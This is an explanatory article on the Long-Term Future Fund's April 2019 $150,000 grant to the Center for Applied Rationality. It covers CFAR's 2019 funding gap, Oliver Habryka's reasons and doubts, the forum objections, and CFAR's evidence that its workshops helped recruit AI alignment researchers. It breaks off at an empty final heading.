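# The Long-Term Future Fund's $150,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality in April 2019

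## What was the grant, and why was CFAR short of money in 2019?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a charitable fund that pools donations and gives them to work meant to improve humanity's long-term future. It is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, named after effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of the LTFF's giving goes to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and especially the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. In April 2019 the fund announced a $150,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. The grant was unrestricted, so CFAR could spend it on any part of its work.

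Five volunteers with other jobs chose the fund's grants at the time: Matt Fallshaw, Oliver Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Formally, they only made recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, and CEA had to approve each one before any money was paid out. Habryka, who worked on the online forum LessWrong, wrote the public explanation of the CFAR grant.

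CFAR came out of the same circle of people who worry about AI. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR's origins to 2011, when Anna Salamon volunteered to work on a problem her colleagues kept meeting, that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. Salamon had worked since 2008 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley nonprofit. MIRI does research, with the stated mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world (MIRI, 2017).

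CFAR's standard offering was the intro workshop, also called the mainline workshop. CFAR (2019) described its workshops as immersive four-and-a-half-day retreats where instructors teach techniques for forming accurate beliefs, working through disagreements and getting things done. In one technique, double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. The groups were small. CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019) reported 29 participants at the first mainline workshop in its new venue at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR had 909 workshop alumni by July 2017, according to Rice and Naik.

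CFAR taught clear thinking, and its connection to the fund's long-term aims became explicit in December 2016, when Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. From February 2018 CFAR and MIRI jointly ran a series of four-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), with eight in the first year. The workshops introduced AI risk, the basics of CFAR's methods and technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. CFAR hoped they would bring recruits to MIRI and build a wider community of computer scientists who understood the problem.

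### The April 2019 round

Early in 2019 the fund took applications for about a month. It then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, equal to more than three quarters of the total it went on to recommend in grants, and reopened applications for another two weeks. Almost 100 applications came in.

Habryka explained the selection process in comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's (2019) announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The members put all the applications into a spreadsheet, where they and two advisers could score each one from -5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. Over a series of video calls, they then discussed every application that had at least one supporter, agreed on whom to interview or ask for references, and met again. Habryka also discussed some of the harder cases one to one. Scores changed a good deal, and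 by the end almost every successful application had two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some members were unhappy with this scoring, which Habryka said favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. In the second half of the review, the members therefore tried another method. Each member proposed grants worth 15% of the budget and further grants worth 45% of it. Grants in a member's 15% went through largely on that member's judgement, unless another member vetoed them. The members then added up the proposals from the 45% shares until the money ran out. The second method produced the same list as the first except for one grant gained and one lost, and the members went with the second.

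The change somewhat affects how one interprets the CFAR grant. If the budget was close to the sum the members eventually recommended, a 15% share was about $138,000, a little less than the $150,000 CFAR received. One enthusiastic member could have covered most of the grant alone, but probably not quite all of it.

The fund's members were also short of time. Habryka estimated that they spent about 80 hours on the round and would have needed another 250 to 500 to properly investigate every unfamiliar applicant. He rejected some applications that looked good because he had no quick way to assess the applicants, and he thought this was probably why the grants tended to go to people the members had already dealt with. CFAR did not have this problem because the members were already familiar with it.

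Two totals are in circulation for the round. In the forum post the members recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The official record, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grants worth $875,150. The $48,000 between them is the sum of two recommendations that the fund never paid:

- A grant of $20,000 was for a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout. It did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The members recommended a revised version in the next round, CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead.
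- A grant of $28,000 was for giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction about scientific thinking, to participants in mathematics olympiads. Here a private donor stepped in before CEA had decided.

Sources differ on the grant's date, but April 2019 is safer to use than March. The official page gives a payout date of 21 March 2019, yet the fund's members warned at the top of their forum post that every grant was still awaiting CEA's checks. Rice and Naik date the CFAR grant 23 April, but the post was probably public earlier, since a forum comment of 9 April links to it. CFAR is therefore very unlikely to have received the money on 21 March, which may just be a bookkeeping date for the whole round.

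CFAR's $150,000 grant was the largest, about 17% of the money paid. Two forecasting projects received the next largest grants, $70,000 each, and MIRI and the AI research nonprofit Ought received $50,000 each. Nearly everything else went to individuals or small teams. One commenter on the post thought that neither individual donors nor a large foundation would have found 20 of the 23 recommended projects on their own. The other three were MIRI, Ought and CFAR.

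CFAR had already received money from the fund when Nick Beckstead was its only manager, a role he held until 2018. In *July 2018*, Beckstead (2018) awarded CFAR $174,021, with a payout date of 15 August. This was more than the 2019 grant in dollars and slightly more as a share of the money given out, at about 19% of the roughly $917,000 that Beckstead granted from the fund at that time. The fund made the 2019 grant because CFAR needed money, but in 2018 Beckstead thought that CFAR and the other recipients were much less short of money than they used to be. He suggested that they spend the grants on saving their employees' time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics.

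### The fundraiser that did not take place

Beckstead's impression was reasonable at the time. In February 2018, executive director Pete Michaud reported in CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates* that CFAR had just finished its most successful fundraiser. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on existential risk, had given $800,000 for the down payment on a permanent venue. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI-safety work, had renewed its support. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018) lists the award as $1,000,000, which Rice and Naik say was to last two years. Michaud called the outcome almost the best case for the year and handed over to a new executive director, Timothy Telleen-Lawton.

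That fundraiser brought in roughly $760,000, though published figures differ slightly. Michaud reported $768,000 from individual donors. Rice and Naik give $759,829, against a target of $740,000, citing a CFAR notice of 10 January 2018. Michaud was writing about seven weeks after the notice, and late gifts would account for the extra $8,000, though CFAR did not say so.

CFAR relied heavily on this money. It usually ran its appeals in December, and what it could do the following year depended partly on how much it raised. During the 2017 appeal, CFAR told its alumni that its plans for 2018 depended significantly on the amount raised and on how soon, and at what price, it could find a venue. A missed appeal at the end of 2018 would therefore hurt CFAR mainly in 2019.

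CFAR missed the appeal because it had mishandled a complaint. In 2017 it had set up a panel of three volunteers, one of them on its staff, to hear disputes in its community and advise on whether to exclude people from its events. In January 2018 the panel received a complaint accusing a member of that community of serious misconduct. In April it recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders followed the recommendation. When allegations became public in September, CFAR disbanded the panel, imposed a provisional ban, apologised and promised to find out what had gone wrong.

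The inquiry took about six months. CFAR's January 2019 newsletter still promised a detailed analysis "soon". In the full account, which Rice and Naik date to 21 March 2019, CFAR accepted most of the criticism it had received. The panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons, so the leaders who acted on the report had not known of them. CFAR thought the leaders should still have noticed how one-sided the report was, and that CFAR had not designed the panel well enough or given it enough resources.

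The link to fundraising comes from Habryka, not from these statements. He wrote that CFAR had decided against an autumn appeal because it would have been "in poor taste" to ask the community for donations before investigating properly and publishing the result. He thought the decision was correct. The timing fits his account, since CFAR's investigation was still under way in December 2018, when it would normally have been asking for money. By the time the fund announced its grant, the full account was out and CFAR no longer had this reason to hold back, but the usual season for giving had passed. CFAR's next appeal opened on 18 December 2019.

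### The accounts

Most of what follows about the size of CFAR's shortfall comes from an informal overview of its finances that it published in December 2019 (CFAR, 2019). The figures leave out LessWrong and two summer programmes for school students, which were legally part of CFAR but had their own funding and management.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | about $2.2 million | about $1.5 million, to 1 December | – |
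| Spending | about $2.6 million | about $1.4 million, to 1 November | about $1.4 million |
| Spending per month | about $130,000, leaving out the venue | about $140,000 | about $115,000 |

The venue distorts the 2018 column. Buying and renovating the Bodega Bay property took some 40% of that year's spending, a little over $1 million, while salaries took about 25%. BERI supplied half of the $2.2 million in income, including $800,000 for the down payment. Excluding the venue from both income and spending leaves around $1.4 million of income and nearly $1.6 million of spending. Because the published figures are heavily rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to $300,000, but CFAR was not building up a reserve. Much of the money from the record appeal had presumably arrived in December 2017, too early to count as 2018 income, and could help cover such a gap. CFAR had no similar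 new funds going into 2019.

The effect shows in CFAR's income from January to November 2019. Grants made up 84% of it, about $1.26 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, BERI, the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker), and an anonymous charitable fund. Workshops brought in the other 16%, about $240,000, so any donations from individuals were too small to appear in the breakdown. Two winters earlier, individuals had given roughly $760,000, about half as much as CFAR's whole income for those eleven months of 2019. The lost appeal therefore explains most of the shortage, though donors might not have matched their record a year later even without the disputes panel affair.

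CFAR had substantial assets on paper. CFAR's *Form 990 (2018)*, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities, lists total assets of $3,628,838 and net assets of $2,661,302. But the assets included a newly bought building, which could not be used to pay salaries, and the return covers the whole legal entity, including money belonging to LessWrong and the summer programmes. The building and the extra projects probably also explain why the return reports spending of $2,329,592 while the overview gives about $2.6 million. The return treats the building as an asset rather than an expense for the year, which lowers the spending figure, but it includes spending on the extra projects, which partly offsets the difference.

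The cash CFAR could freely spend in early 2019 would show how close it came to trouble. Neither the overview nor the summary page of the return gives that figure, but it can be roughly estimated by working backwards. CFAR had $650,000 in cash on 1 December 2019. In the eleven months before, it had taken in about $1.5 million and, if November was like the months before it, spent about $1.54 million. That implies an opening balance of around $700,000, or five months of spending. If CFAR had already counted as income the $215,000 that MIRI still owed it for joint workshops, the opening balance would have been nearer $900,000, or six and a half months of spending. Both estimates are far below the 18 months of runway (the time an organisation can keep going on money it has or firmly expects) that CFAR said it aimed for.

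Runway also includes expected grants, and Open Philanthropy was paying CFAR about $500,000 a year through 2019. How short of money CFAR was in April depended on when that and its other grants arrived, but the overview gives only annual totals. At the end of the year, CFAR counted about $1.4 million, or 12 months of runway, including $575,000 of expected grants and money MIRI owed it. Open Philanthropy had decided to end its general support, so CFAR was looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks.

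The LTFF's $150,000 covered about 1.3 months of spending at the rate CFAR planned for 2020, or just over one month at its 2019 rate. It made up a tenth of CFAR's income for the year to 1 December and replaced about a fifth of what the previous appeal had raised. Habryka still thought there was a good chance that CFAR would have to let a significant part of its staff go without the grant.

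## Why did Oliver Habryka recommend the grant despite his doubts?

Habryka disclosed his tie to CFAR in a note he later added to the top of his write-up. He ran LessWrong, which was legally part of CFAR and got operational support from it, so he was technically a CFAR employee. In the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, he explained that LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring, and that he felt no pressure to go easy on CFAR as an organisation. He said he was a tiny bit more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there, because he worked one floor away from CFAR's offices.

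The write-up is blunt, so politeness probably did little to soften it. LessWrong's own stake in the grant is a larger concern, because LessWrong might have lost some of the support it relied on if CFAR had cut its staff. Habryka did not discuss this in his note.

After the next grant round, Habryka answered a reader's question about how the fund handled conflicts of interest. A member with a possible conflict described it in the shared spreadsheet, and the other members decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, they had always agreed with the member's own view on whether to withdraw. Any member could also veto a grant. If a conflicted member's vote had mattered to the decision, the members described the conflict in the published write-up, and sometimes a colleague with less of a conflict added a second assessment.

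Given that practice, the note on CFAR suggests that Habryka voted and that his vote counted. Nobody added a second assessment. Habryka also mentioned that CEA was drafting a stricter policy on members who recommend grants to their own organisations or closely related ones, a description that fits the CFAR grant quite well.

The fund usually had the member most enthusiastic about a grant write it up, if that member had time, so the case for CFAR probably came from its strongest supporter on the fund. However, Habryka was unusually open about his thinking. He wrote in his preface, which the fund also printed in its official record, that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants, but that he had tried to give the reasons that actually persuaded him, along with his biggest hesitations.

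### How the intro workshops had helped

Habryka thought CFAR's intro workshops had done a lot of good in the past. He credited them with spreading epistemic norms, meaning shared standards for what counts as good reasoning and evidence, and with making some participants much better at their work, including many who were already working on existential risk. He also thought the workshops had brought people only loosely attached to effective altruism or the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong and CFAR) into close social contact with those working on existential risk.

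He cared most about the norms. His example was double crux, which he said had caught on in both communities and improved how people there spread and judged ideas and decided which projects to fund. He thought most of these communities' value might come from having such norms, much as science depends on scientists agreeing about what counts as valid evidence.

His main example was AI risk. Many of the early arguments for taking it seriously seemed weird to people who expect experiments or data. The arguments were hard to test that way because they rested on philosophical reasoning, game theory and models of technological progress. Habryka thought they held up well on those terms, but that developing them required a group of people with the habits of thought to produce such arguments, judge them and discuss them at length. This is close to Salamon's original motive for the work that became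 CFAR.

Habryka's argument explains why a community might need good norms more convincingly than it shows that CFAR supplied them. Double crux is a single technique, and Habryka credited a well-known series of essays on LessWrong with a similar effect. Norms that help people accept sound but untestable arguments could also help them accept unsound ones, unless the norms also help people tell the two apart. Habryka evidently believed that they did, but he offered no test of this. He also didn't estimate how many participants had improved or changed direction, although CFAR had collected some evidence on this question.

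### Why he doubted that it would continue

Most of Habryka's doubts were about staffing. He wrote that all of CFAR's founding staff and many other early employees had left, and that he expected organisations to get a lot worse when this happens. Julia Galef had left to start her own project. Andrew Critch had left for the trading firm Jane Street, then moved to MIRI and later founded BERI. Duncan Sabien still taught at some workshops, but Habryka thought he was planning to stop.

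Habryka first wrote that Anna Salamon had reduced her involvement and seemed to have much less say in CFAR's broad strategy, though she still helped with daily operations, the curriculum and the workshops for programmers. After talking to her, he added a note that he was now less certain of this and "currently confused". He had expected CFAR's quality to slip because Salamon, Galef and Critch were less involved, so if Salamon was still helping to steer CFAR, he had a good deal less reason for this concern. Either way, the statement that all the founding staff had left was too strong.

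A former CFAR instructor who applied to the fund in the same round thought instead that most ex-employees had left because of burnout. In his writeup of her application, Habryka noted that, to his knowledge, CFAR had never had enough money to pay high salaries. Better funding might help with that, though it would not bring back people like Critch who had left to do other important work.

Habryka also had the impression from recent conversations that the remaining staff were no longer excited about the intro workshops, did not want to run more of them, and would mostly rather improve other parts of CFAR. He thought the intro workshops were probably among CFAR's best ways to have a large effect. CFAR was also struggling to attract top talent, partly because some of its best people had left and partly because it seemed to lack momentum. He considered this especially bad for CFAR because its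 instructors are supposed to exemplify the skills they teach.

His remaining doubt was about what participants learned. The intro workshops had always focused on productivity and reaching one's goals, which rationalists call instrumental rationality. But the original staff cared deeply about epistemic rationality, or forming true beliefs, and passed this on through small conversations and CFAR's general culture. The current staff seemed to care less about it. If they kept teaching the same productivity material, participants would lose much of the benefit Habryka valued most.

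His doubts are connected, because if the norms came more from the instructors than from the lessons, losing the early instructors would damage the norms most, and those were what he hoped to fund.

### The case for a bridging grant

Habryka was quite positive about the workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran for programmers. He expected MIRI to fund them anyway, so a donation to CFAR would affect them less than it would affect the intro workshops, but they still needed CFAR to exist and provide instructors. They could focus almost entirely on epistemic rationality, and he hoped CFAR would use them to develop new teaching material. He had been unhappy over the previous year with how CFAR communicated its ideas, which he thought lacked robust and transparent reasoning, but he expected CFAR to improve after its mistakes over the disputes panel.

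These points made Habryka more hopeful, but he recommended the grant mainly because of timing. He feared that CFAR would have to lay off staff or take some other irreversible step, and he had not had time to work out where it was heading. A grant of $150,000 seemed enough for CFAR to avoid drastic steps until the next round, by which time he planned to have a firmer view of how much funding it should get.

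Habryka based his recommendations on how much difference additional money would make, as his grant to MIRI in the same round shows. He called MIRI one of the most competent teams in the field and placed a lot of trust in its decisions, but he recommended only $50,000 for it because its finances were solid. CFAR got three times as much despite his serious doubts about it. Habryka was not fully comfortable with this approach, and wondered in the MIRI write-up whether funders should give more to their best guesses even when those organisations have no obvious funding gap.

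Some simple arithmetic shows what the bridging argument requires. Let *q* be the chance that CFAR would make deep cuts without the grant and avoid them with it. Let *p* be the chance that a proper review would find CFAR worth keeping whole, and *V* the value that the cuts would destroy in that case. The grant then preserves an expected value of *p* × *q* × *V*, on top of whatever good CFAR does with the money in the meantime. Habryka gave no such numbers, so these are only for illustration:

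- If *p* and *q* are both one half, *V* has to exceed $600,000 for this benefit alone to justify $150,000. That is a little over four months of CFAR's spending in 2019, and it seems plausible that replacing a trained team would cost as much.
- If *q* is only one tenth, because someone else would probably have rescued CFAR, *V* has to exceed $3 million, or about 21 months of spending. This is much harder to believe.

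The grant's value therefore depends a lot on what CFAR's other funders would have done without it. Habryka does not discuss them in his write-up, apart from MIRI's part in the programmer workshops. They were paying for most of CFAR's work, and a funder already giving CFAR several hundred thousand dollars a year might well have paid some of it early, or given more, to prevent layoffs. But each funder might also have waited for another to act, in which case an early grant from the fund would have been useful.

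Whether $150,000 was enough also depended on other funders. In the comments, Habryka guessed that the fund would take new applications in about two months, and later noted that it had been closer to three. The next grants came in August, about four months after the April announcement. The grant covered only about a month of CFAR's spending, so CFAR needed other money coming in to reach the next round. For the grant to be both necessary and sufficient, the gap left after all other funding had to be fairly close to $150,000. Habryka may have known from his conversations with CFAR that it was, but he did not publish the figures.

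Waiting is also only worthwhile if the funder learns something in the meantime. Habryka's main obstacle was a lack of time, and he could easily interview the staff. In a few months of conversations, he could learn whether they still wanted to run intro workshops and who was setting the strategy. He could learn much less about whether new instructors would pass on truth-seeking as well as the old ones had, since an effect on a community's norms might take years to show.

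### Objections in the comments

Milan Griffes, a commenter on the forum post, asked Habryka why he would give CFAR a large, unrestricted grant when he had such concerns about it, and whether a smaller grant might push CFAR to change until it could cover its costs. Griffes also asked what Habryka would learn before the next round that would make him more confident, and whether letting CFAR carry on as usual was the best way for a funder to learn about it.

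A CFAR donor objected to the goal of funding CFAR from workshop fees. The donor mainly hoped that CFAR would improve the thinking of people who might influence existential risks, including mainstream AI researchers with no interest in effective altruism. The donor thought free places were important for attracting the most influential of these people. Griffes agreed that CFAR should not aim to rely entirely on fees, but he wanted it to have a "survival mode" in which fees would support a core staff and keep CFAR running if a fundraiser failed.

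CFAR's workshop income for most of 2019 would have paid for less than two months of its spending. To live on that income, CFAR would have had to make the kind of cuts the grant was meant to prevent. To earn much more, it would probably have had to run more intro workshops, which Habryka would have liked but the staff apparently would not. It would also have had a reason to favour people who could pay over people who might work on AI risk. Griffes had a point that depending on one annual appeal was dangerous, but a smaller grant in April 2019 would have been a risky way to fix that.

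Another reader was harsher, and wanted the fund to insist that CFAR reduce its staff if it needed grants like this to survive.

Habryka answered Griffes in two parts. On the size of the grant, he said he was still quite positive about CFAR overall, and that its total impact had easily been worth the resources it had used. He thought there was a significant probability that CFAR was on the right track. He also did not want it to make irreversible cuts because it had skipped its fundraiser, a decision he believed was right. This last point is partly about incentives, since other organisations have a reason not to admit their mistakes if one loses its staff for doing so.

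Habryka said he had considered attaching conditions to the grant for quite a while. He decided that funders should be very hesitant to impose them without knowing in detail how an organisation works, because things that look easy to change from outside are often hard to change for good reasons. Conditions can also set funder and recipient against each other. The recipient has an incentive to do the minimum that meets the terms, and becomes less open with the funder. He preferred to give money without conditions, suggest concrete changes, and explain what would lead him to fund the organisation again or change his mind.

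Describing what would earn an organisation its next grant puts less pressure on it than a formal condition would, but an organisation that is short of money will still listen carefully. It can also argue back, and if the funder turns out to be wrong, the funder won't have forced a bad change.

Habryka expected to talk to most of CFAR's staff over the coming weeks and then do one of three things:

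1. recommend a set of changes, with funding conditional on them;
2. decide that CFAR needed no more money from the fund;
3. become convinced that CFAR's current plans made sense and that it should have enough money to carry them out.

Listing conditional funding did not contradict what Habryka had told Griffes, because after the review he would have the detailed knowledge he lacked in April.

Griffes suggested that their disagreement might depend on whether the mechanism behind CFAR's past impact had already broken. Habryka agreed, saying that if he ended up supporting CFAR's plans, he expected it would be because whatever had made CFAR work was still working. He also said his model was that it "did not break", which sounds more confident than the write-up, where he had traced much of the benefit to early staff who had since left. The two statements are consistent only if enough of CFAR's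 value lay in its techniques, its reputation and its remaining people, and he had not yet checked whether it did.

In his audit of the whole round, the commenter Evan Gaensbauer counted 20 recommendations, worth $673,150, that other donors would have missed. After reading or skimming more than 180 comments, he also made a more cautious estimate that left out four grants about which several commenters had unresolved concerns: the grant for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, two grants to individuals without a specific project, and one to the forecasting platform Metaculus. That left 16 grants worth $535,150, or about 58% of the round's money.

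The four contested grants came to $138,000, so CFAR's $150,000 was not among them. That is only weak evidence that readers were happy with the CFAR grant, since Griffes and at least one other person had challenged it. Gaensbauer had already left CFAR out of his 20 because it was an established organisation of the kind larger funders support anyway, so on his measure the fund earned no credit for the largest grant of the round. But CFAR hardly needed the fund to discover it, and Habryka was worried about whether anyone else would fund it in time.

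## Was rationality training a sound use of money meant to reduce AI risk?

Keeping CFAR's staff together was worth $150,000 to the fund only if teaching people to reason better reduces AI risk. CFAR had made that idea the basis of its programme in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that poor collective thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. She described AI safety as a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions good enough for others to copy. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to the fairly small number of people working on existential risk, rather than try to spread its own current views on AI.

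Salamon had in mind AI students and researchers who cared about safety, effective altruists deciding on their careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. CFAR would keep running its general workshops, partly because she valued an independent community of such people and partly because it needed the fees.

Salamon called the strategy "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A 90% forecast that comes true scores 0.01, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. The commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out that lower scores are better, so CFAR should want to reduce them, not raise them. The name still suggests that CFAR could have measured whether its alumni made better forecasts.

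### Objections to the new focus

Many readers wanted CFAR to stay neutral between causes. Some of them agreed that AI safety was extremely important, and for that reason thought CFAR should avoid the AI safety label, which might put off undecided people. One participant in a workshop that May had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI.

Salamon replied nine days after the first post, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give students the information they would want, even if it might lead them to conclusions CFAR thought wrong. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers with other views and avoid methods that would work less well if students understood them. But she said CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally. She admitted that she had handled the matter badly with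 two colleagues, Galef and an instructor known as Val, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation.

This did not satisfy a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011 and now expected to stop donating. The lawyer feared that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported that worry. Progress on AI risk was also very hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can look up the global average temperature, but only technical experts could tell whether CFAR was helping with AI, and CFAR hoped to train those experts.

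Other commenters answered that an open commitment had benefits. When people in a group know that the others are serious about AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another, which is harder if the group claims to have no favourite cause.

The lawyer's worry about bias is hard to dismiss. If nearly everyone involved agrees that AI risk comes first, they will tend to see a technique that leads people to other priorities as a bad one. Salamon's promises cover how instructors treat each student, so instructors could keep all of them while CFAR gradually stopped teaching such techniques. But CFAR's leaders held these views before they announced them, and once they had, students could allow for the bias.

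In practice, the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The lawyer objected to CFAR spending all its effort on AI researchers, but not to it spending about half. By CFAR's count, about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019 went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research. The rest was meant to serve the same mission, but CFAR had not limited its training to AI researchers.

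### Results that a track record misses

Habryka judged CFAR largely by its track record. The CFAR donor who answered Griffes in April 2019 thought most of CFAR's expected value lay in possible results that its track record did not measure. For example, an influential AI researcher might take a free place and reason better about risk for years afterwards.

CFAR may already have helped bring money into AI safety. A commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* gave it some of the credit for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, because FLI's leaders had attended CFAR and CFAR had inspired many of its volunteers. FLI then held a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. If CFAR deserved credit for even 5% of that pledge, its share would be $500,000,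 over three times the fund's grant. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists FLI among the case studies CFAR published about its impact in January 2017.

One such success, chosen in hindsight, is weak evidence of what another $150,000 would achieve. FLI's founders might have held the same conference without attending a workshop. CFAR's open focus on AI safety may also have made it harder to attract the researchers the donor most wanted to reach, if some of them shared the view of the participant who was glad that CFAR was kept separate from MIRI.

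The donor was right that a survey of ordinary participants can easily miss rare, large successes. But if most of a programme's value is supposed to come from results nobody has measured, almost no measurement can count against it. CFAR could have reported some intermediate results, such as how many mainstream researchers accepted free places and what they did differently afterwards. The main figures it published in December 2019 cover people who went to work on AI safety, so they leave out the group the donor had in mind.

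### CFAR's ideas and its fees

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but did not end up paying it. A commenter on that recommendation asked which of CFAR's ideas had done the most for effective altruism or the world, and doubted that two of the best known were new. To the commenter, "Murphyjitsu", a planning exercise in which people imagine that their plan has failed and ask why, seemed to be the existing premortem technique, and double crux seemed to amount to agreeing on which premise is in dispute.

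Habryka accepted the first point. He believed that CFAR's handbook credited the premortem and that CFAR had renamed it because participants did not remember the old name. He saw CFAR mainly as a school that made findings from cognitive science and other fields usable, and that also did a little research. Much of its work was teaching a technique, finding that it was vague or did not work, and trying again.

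They disagreed more about double crux. In CFAR's definition, which the critic quoted, two people disagree about a claim A, such as that middle-school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim B on which they also disagree, such as that uniforms reduce bullying. B qualifies only if the person who believes A would drop A if B turned out false, and the other would accept A if B turned out true.

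The critic said that B is simply a premise. Habryka replied that people rarely hold their beliefs as a list of premises. He could not list his premises for thinking *Nature* is the most prestigious science journal, but he could probably say what would change his mind. B does work as a premise in the argument for A, as the critic said, but most disputed premises are not cruxes, because people would often keep their conclusion if they gave one up. Double crux has people look for a premise that would change their conclusion, and that could be useful even if the idea behind it is simple.

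The grant should be judged by whether people who learned these techniques from CFAR reasoned better than they would have after reading about them, not by the techniques' originality. Neither side offered evidence comparing the two ways of learning.

The critic also asked why CFAR charged for its advice when it could put everything online for free, and compared it with 80,000 Hours, a charity that publishes career advice for effective altruists. The critic thought 80,000 Hours would lose practically all its value if it replaced its website with four-day retreats at £3,000 a head and gave its written material only to attendees.

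Habryka made several points in reply:

- Few people learn calculus from a textbook alone, and he thought CFAR's subject was similar. Students need exercises and a teacher in the room who can correct them.
- CFAR cut or waived the fee for promising people who could not afford it, especially those likely to work on the long-term future. People who paid in full helped to cover these places.
- When CFAR started, the effective altruism community barely existed, so it could not have lived on donations.
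- Charging was a basic check that CFAR offered something people valued.

His comparison with teaching is fair, and it explains why a free handbook could not replace the workshops. But it doesn't explain why CFAR should keep the handbook from people who would never attend a workshop, and on this point the critic was largely right. Habryka himself favoured publishing it, and in December CFAR announced that it would, saying that its reservations had faded and that it wanted more public criticism.

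The argument about fees fit CFAR's earlier years better than 2019. By then donors and foundations were paying for most of what CFAR did, including most of the cost of free places. Willingness to pay is also weak evidence that the workshops reduced AI risk. People who paid expected to benefit, but they could have become more productive, for example, without reasoning any better about AI.

CFAR was partly to blame for the confusion about its purpose. In December 2019, it admitted that it had explained its goals badly, even to its own staff, and that its name made people think it wanted to make everyone more rational. It described its real aim as spreading particular epistemic norms among a particular group of people.

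### CFAR's evidence of its impact

Open Philanthropy already had doubts about CFAR's management and operations in 2016. In its write-up of a $1,035,000 grant over two years, quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, it saw "only limited improvements" over the previous two years. A possible exception was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR had run for almost three weeks in July 2015 and which Open Philanthropy understood had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. So even before CFAR changed its focus, the recent work that most impressed this major funder was recruitment for AI research.

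Recruitment is also what CFAR measured best. In December 2019 it counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Thirty-eight of them had attended a workshop of some kind, and CFAR believed that workshops had played some real part in the careers of at least 15.

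The figure of 38, or 58%, is less impressive than it sounds, because CFAR also taught people who already worked in the field. For example, it held workshops for MIRI researchers in November 2017 and at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 or 2019. Someone who attended one of these would add to the 38 even though CFAR hadn't recruited them. The 15 careers, 23% of the total, are much more relevant, but CFAR included them if a workshop had played a "non-trivial causal role". That is a much weaker standard than requiring that the person would otherwise have done something else.

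By December 2019, 12 graduates of AIRCS, the workshops CFAR ran with MIRI, had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. CFAR thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of these. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, Ought and OpenAI. Three of the 12 had since left their positions, two of which were internships, and were not working as alignment researchers. At least some of the nine are probably also among the 15 careers, so adding the two figures would probably count some people twice.

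The AIRCS figures look good for a programme less than two years old. CFAR said that similar programmes had often taken a couple of years to show their effects, so more recruits might follow. But CFAR chose the participants partly for their technical skill, and people who apply for a workshop on AI risk are already more likely than most programmers to end up working on it. CFAR acknowledged that, even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants could judge well what would have happened without a workshop. To its credit, it included this warning even though the post containing the estimates also asked for donations.

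CFAR had tried to study its participants more systematically. In 2015 it published a longitudinal study, which tracked people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Such a study can show whether alumni changed, but people who sign up for a self-improvement course may well be changing already. Isolating the workshops' effect requires comparing alumni with similar people who did not attend.

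CFAR ran a randomised trial, in which chance decided who got a workshop place. A commenter on the EA Forum later called the results disappointing, though he doubted that they were the main reason CFAR changed its approach. His passing remark is weak evidence, but the trial had the best design of any study of CFAR's workshops, and it is the only one reported to have had disappointing results.

CFAR also ran at least two experiments on probability estimates, the skill closest to "Brier boosting". A reader who asked why it had published only one was told that the second had not been written up yet. At the end of 2019, CFAR still thought it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops, and wanted to hire someone to help Dan Keys gather and analyse more data.

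### The cost of a recruit

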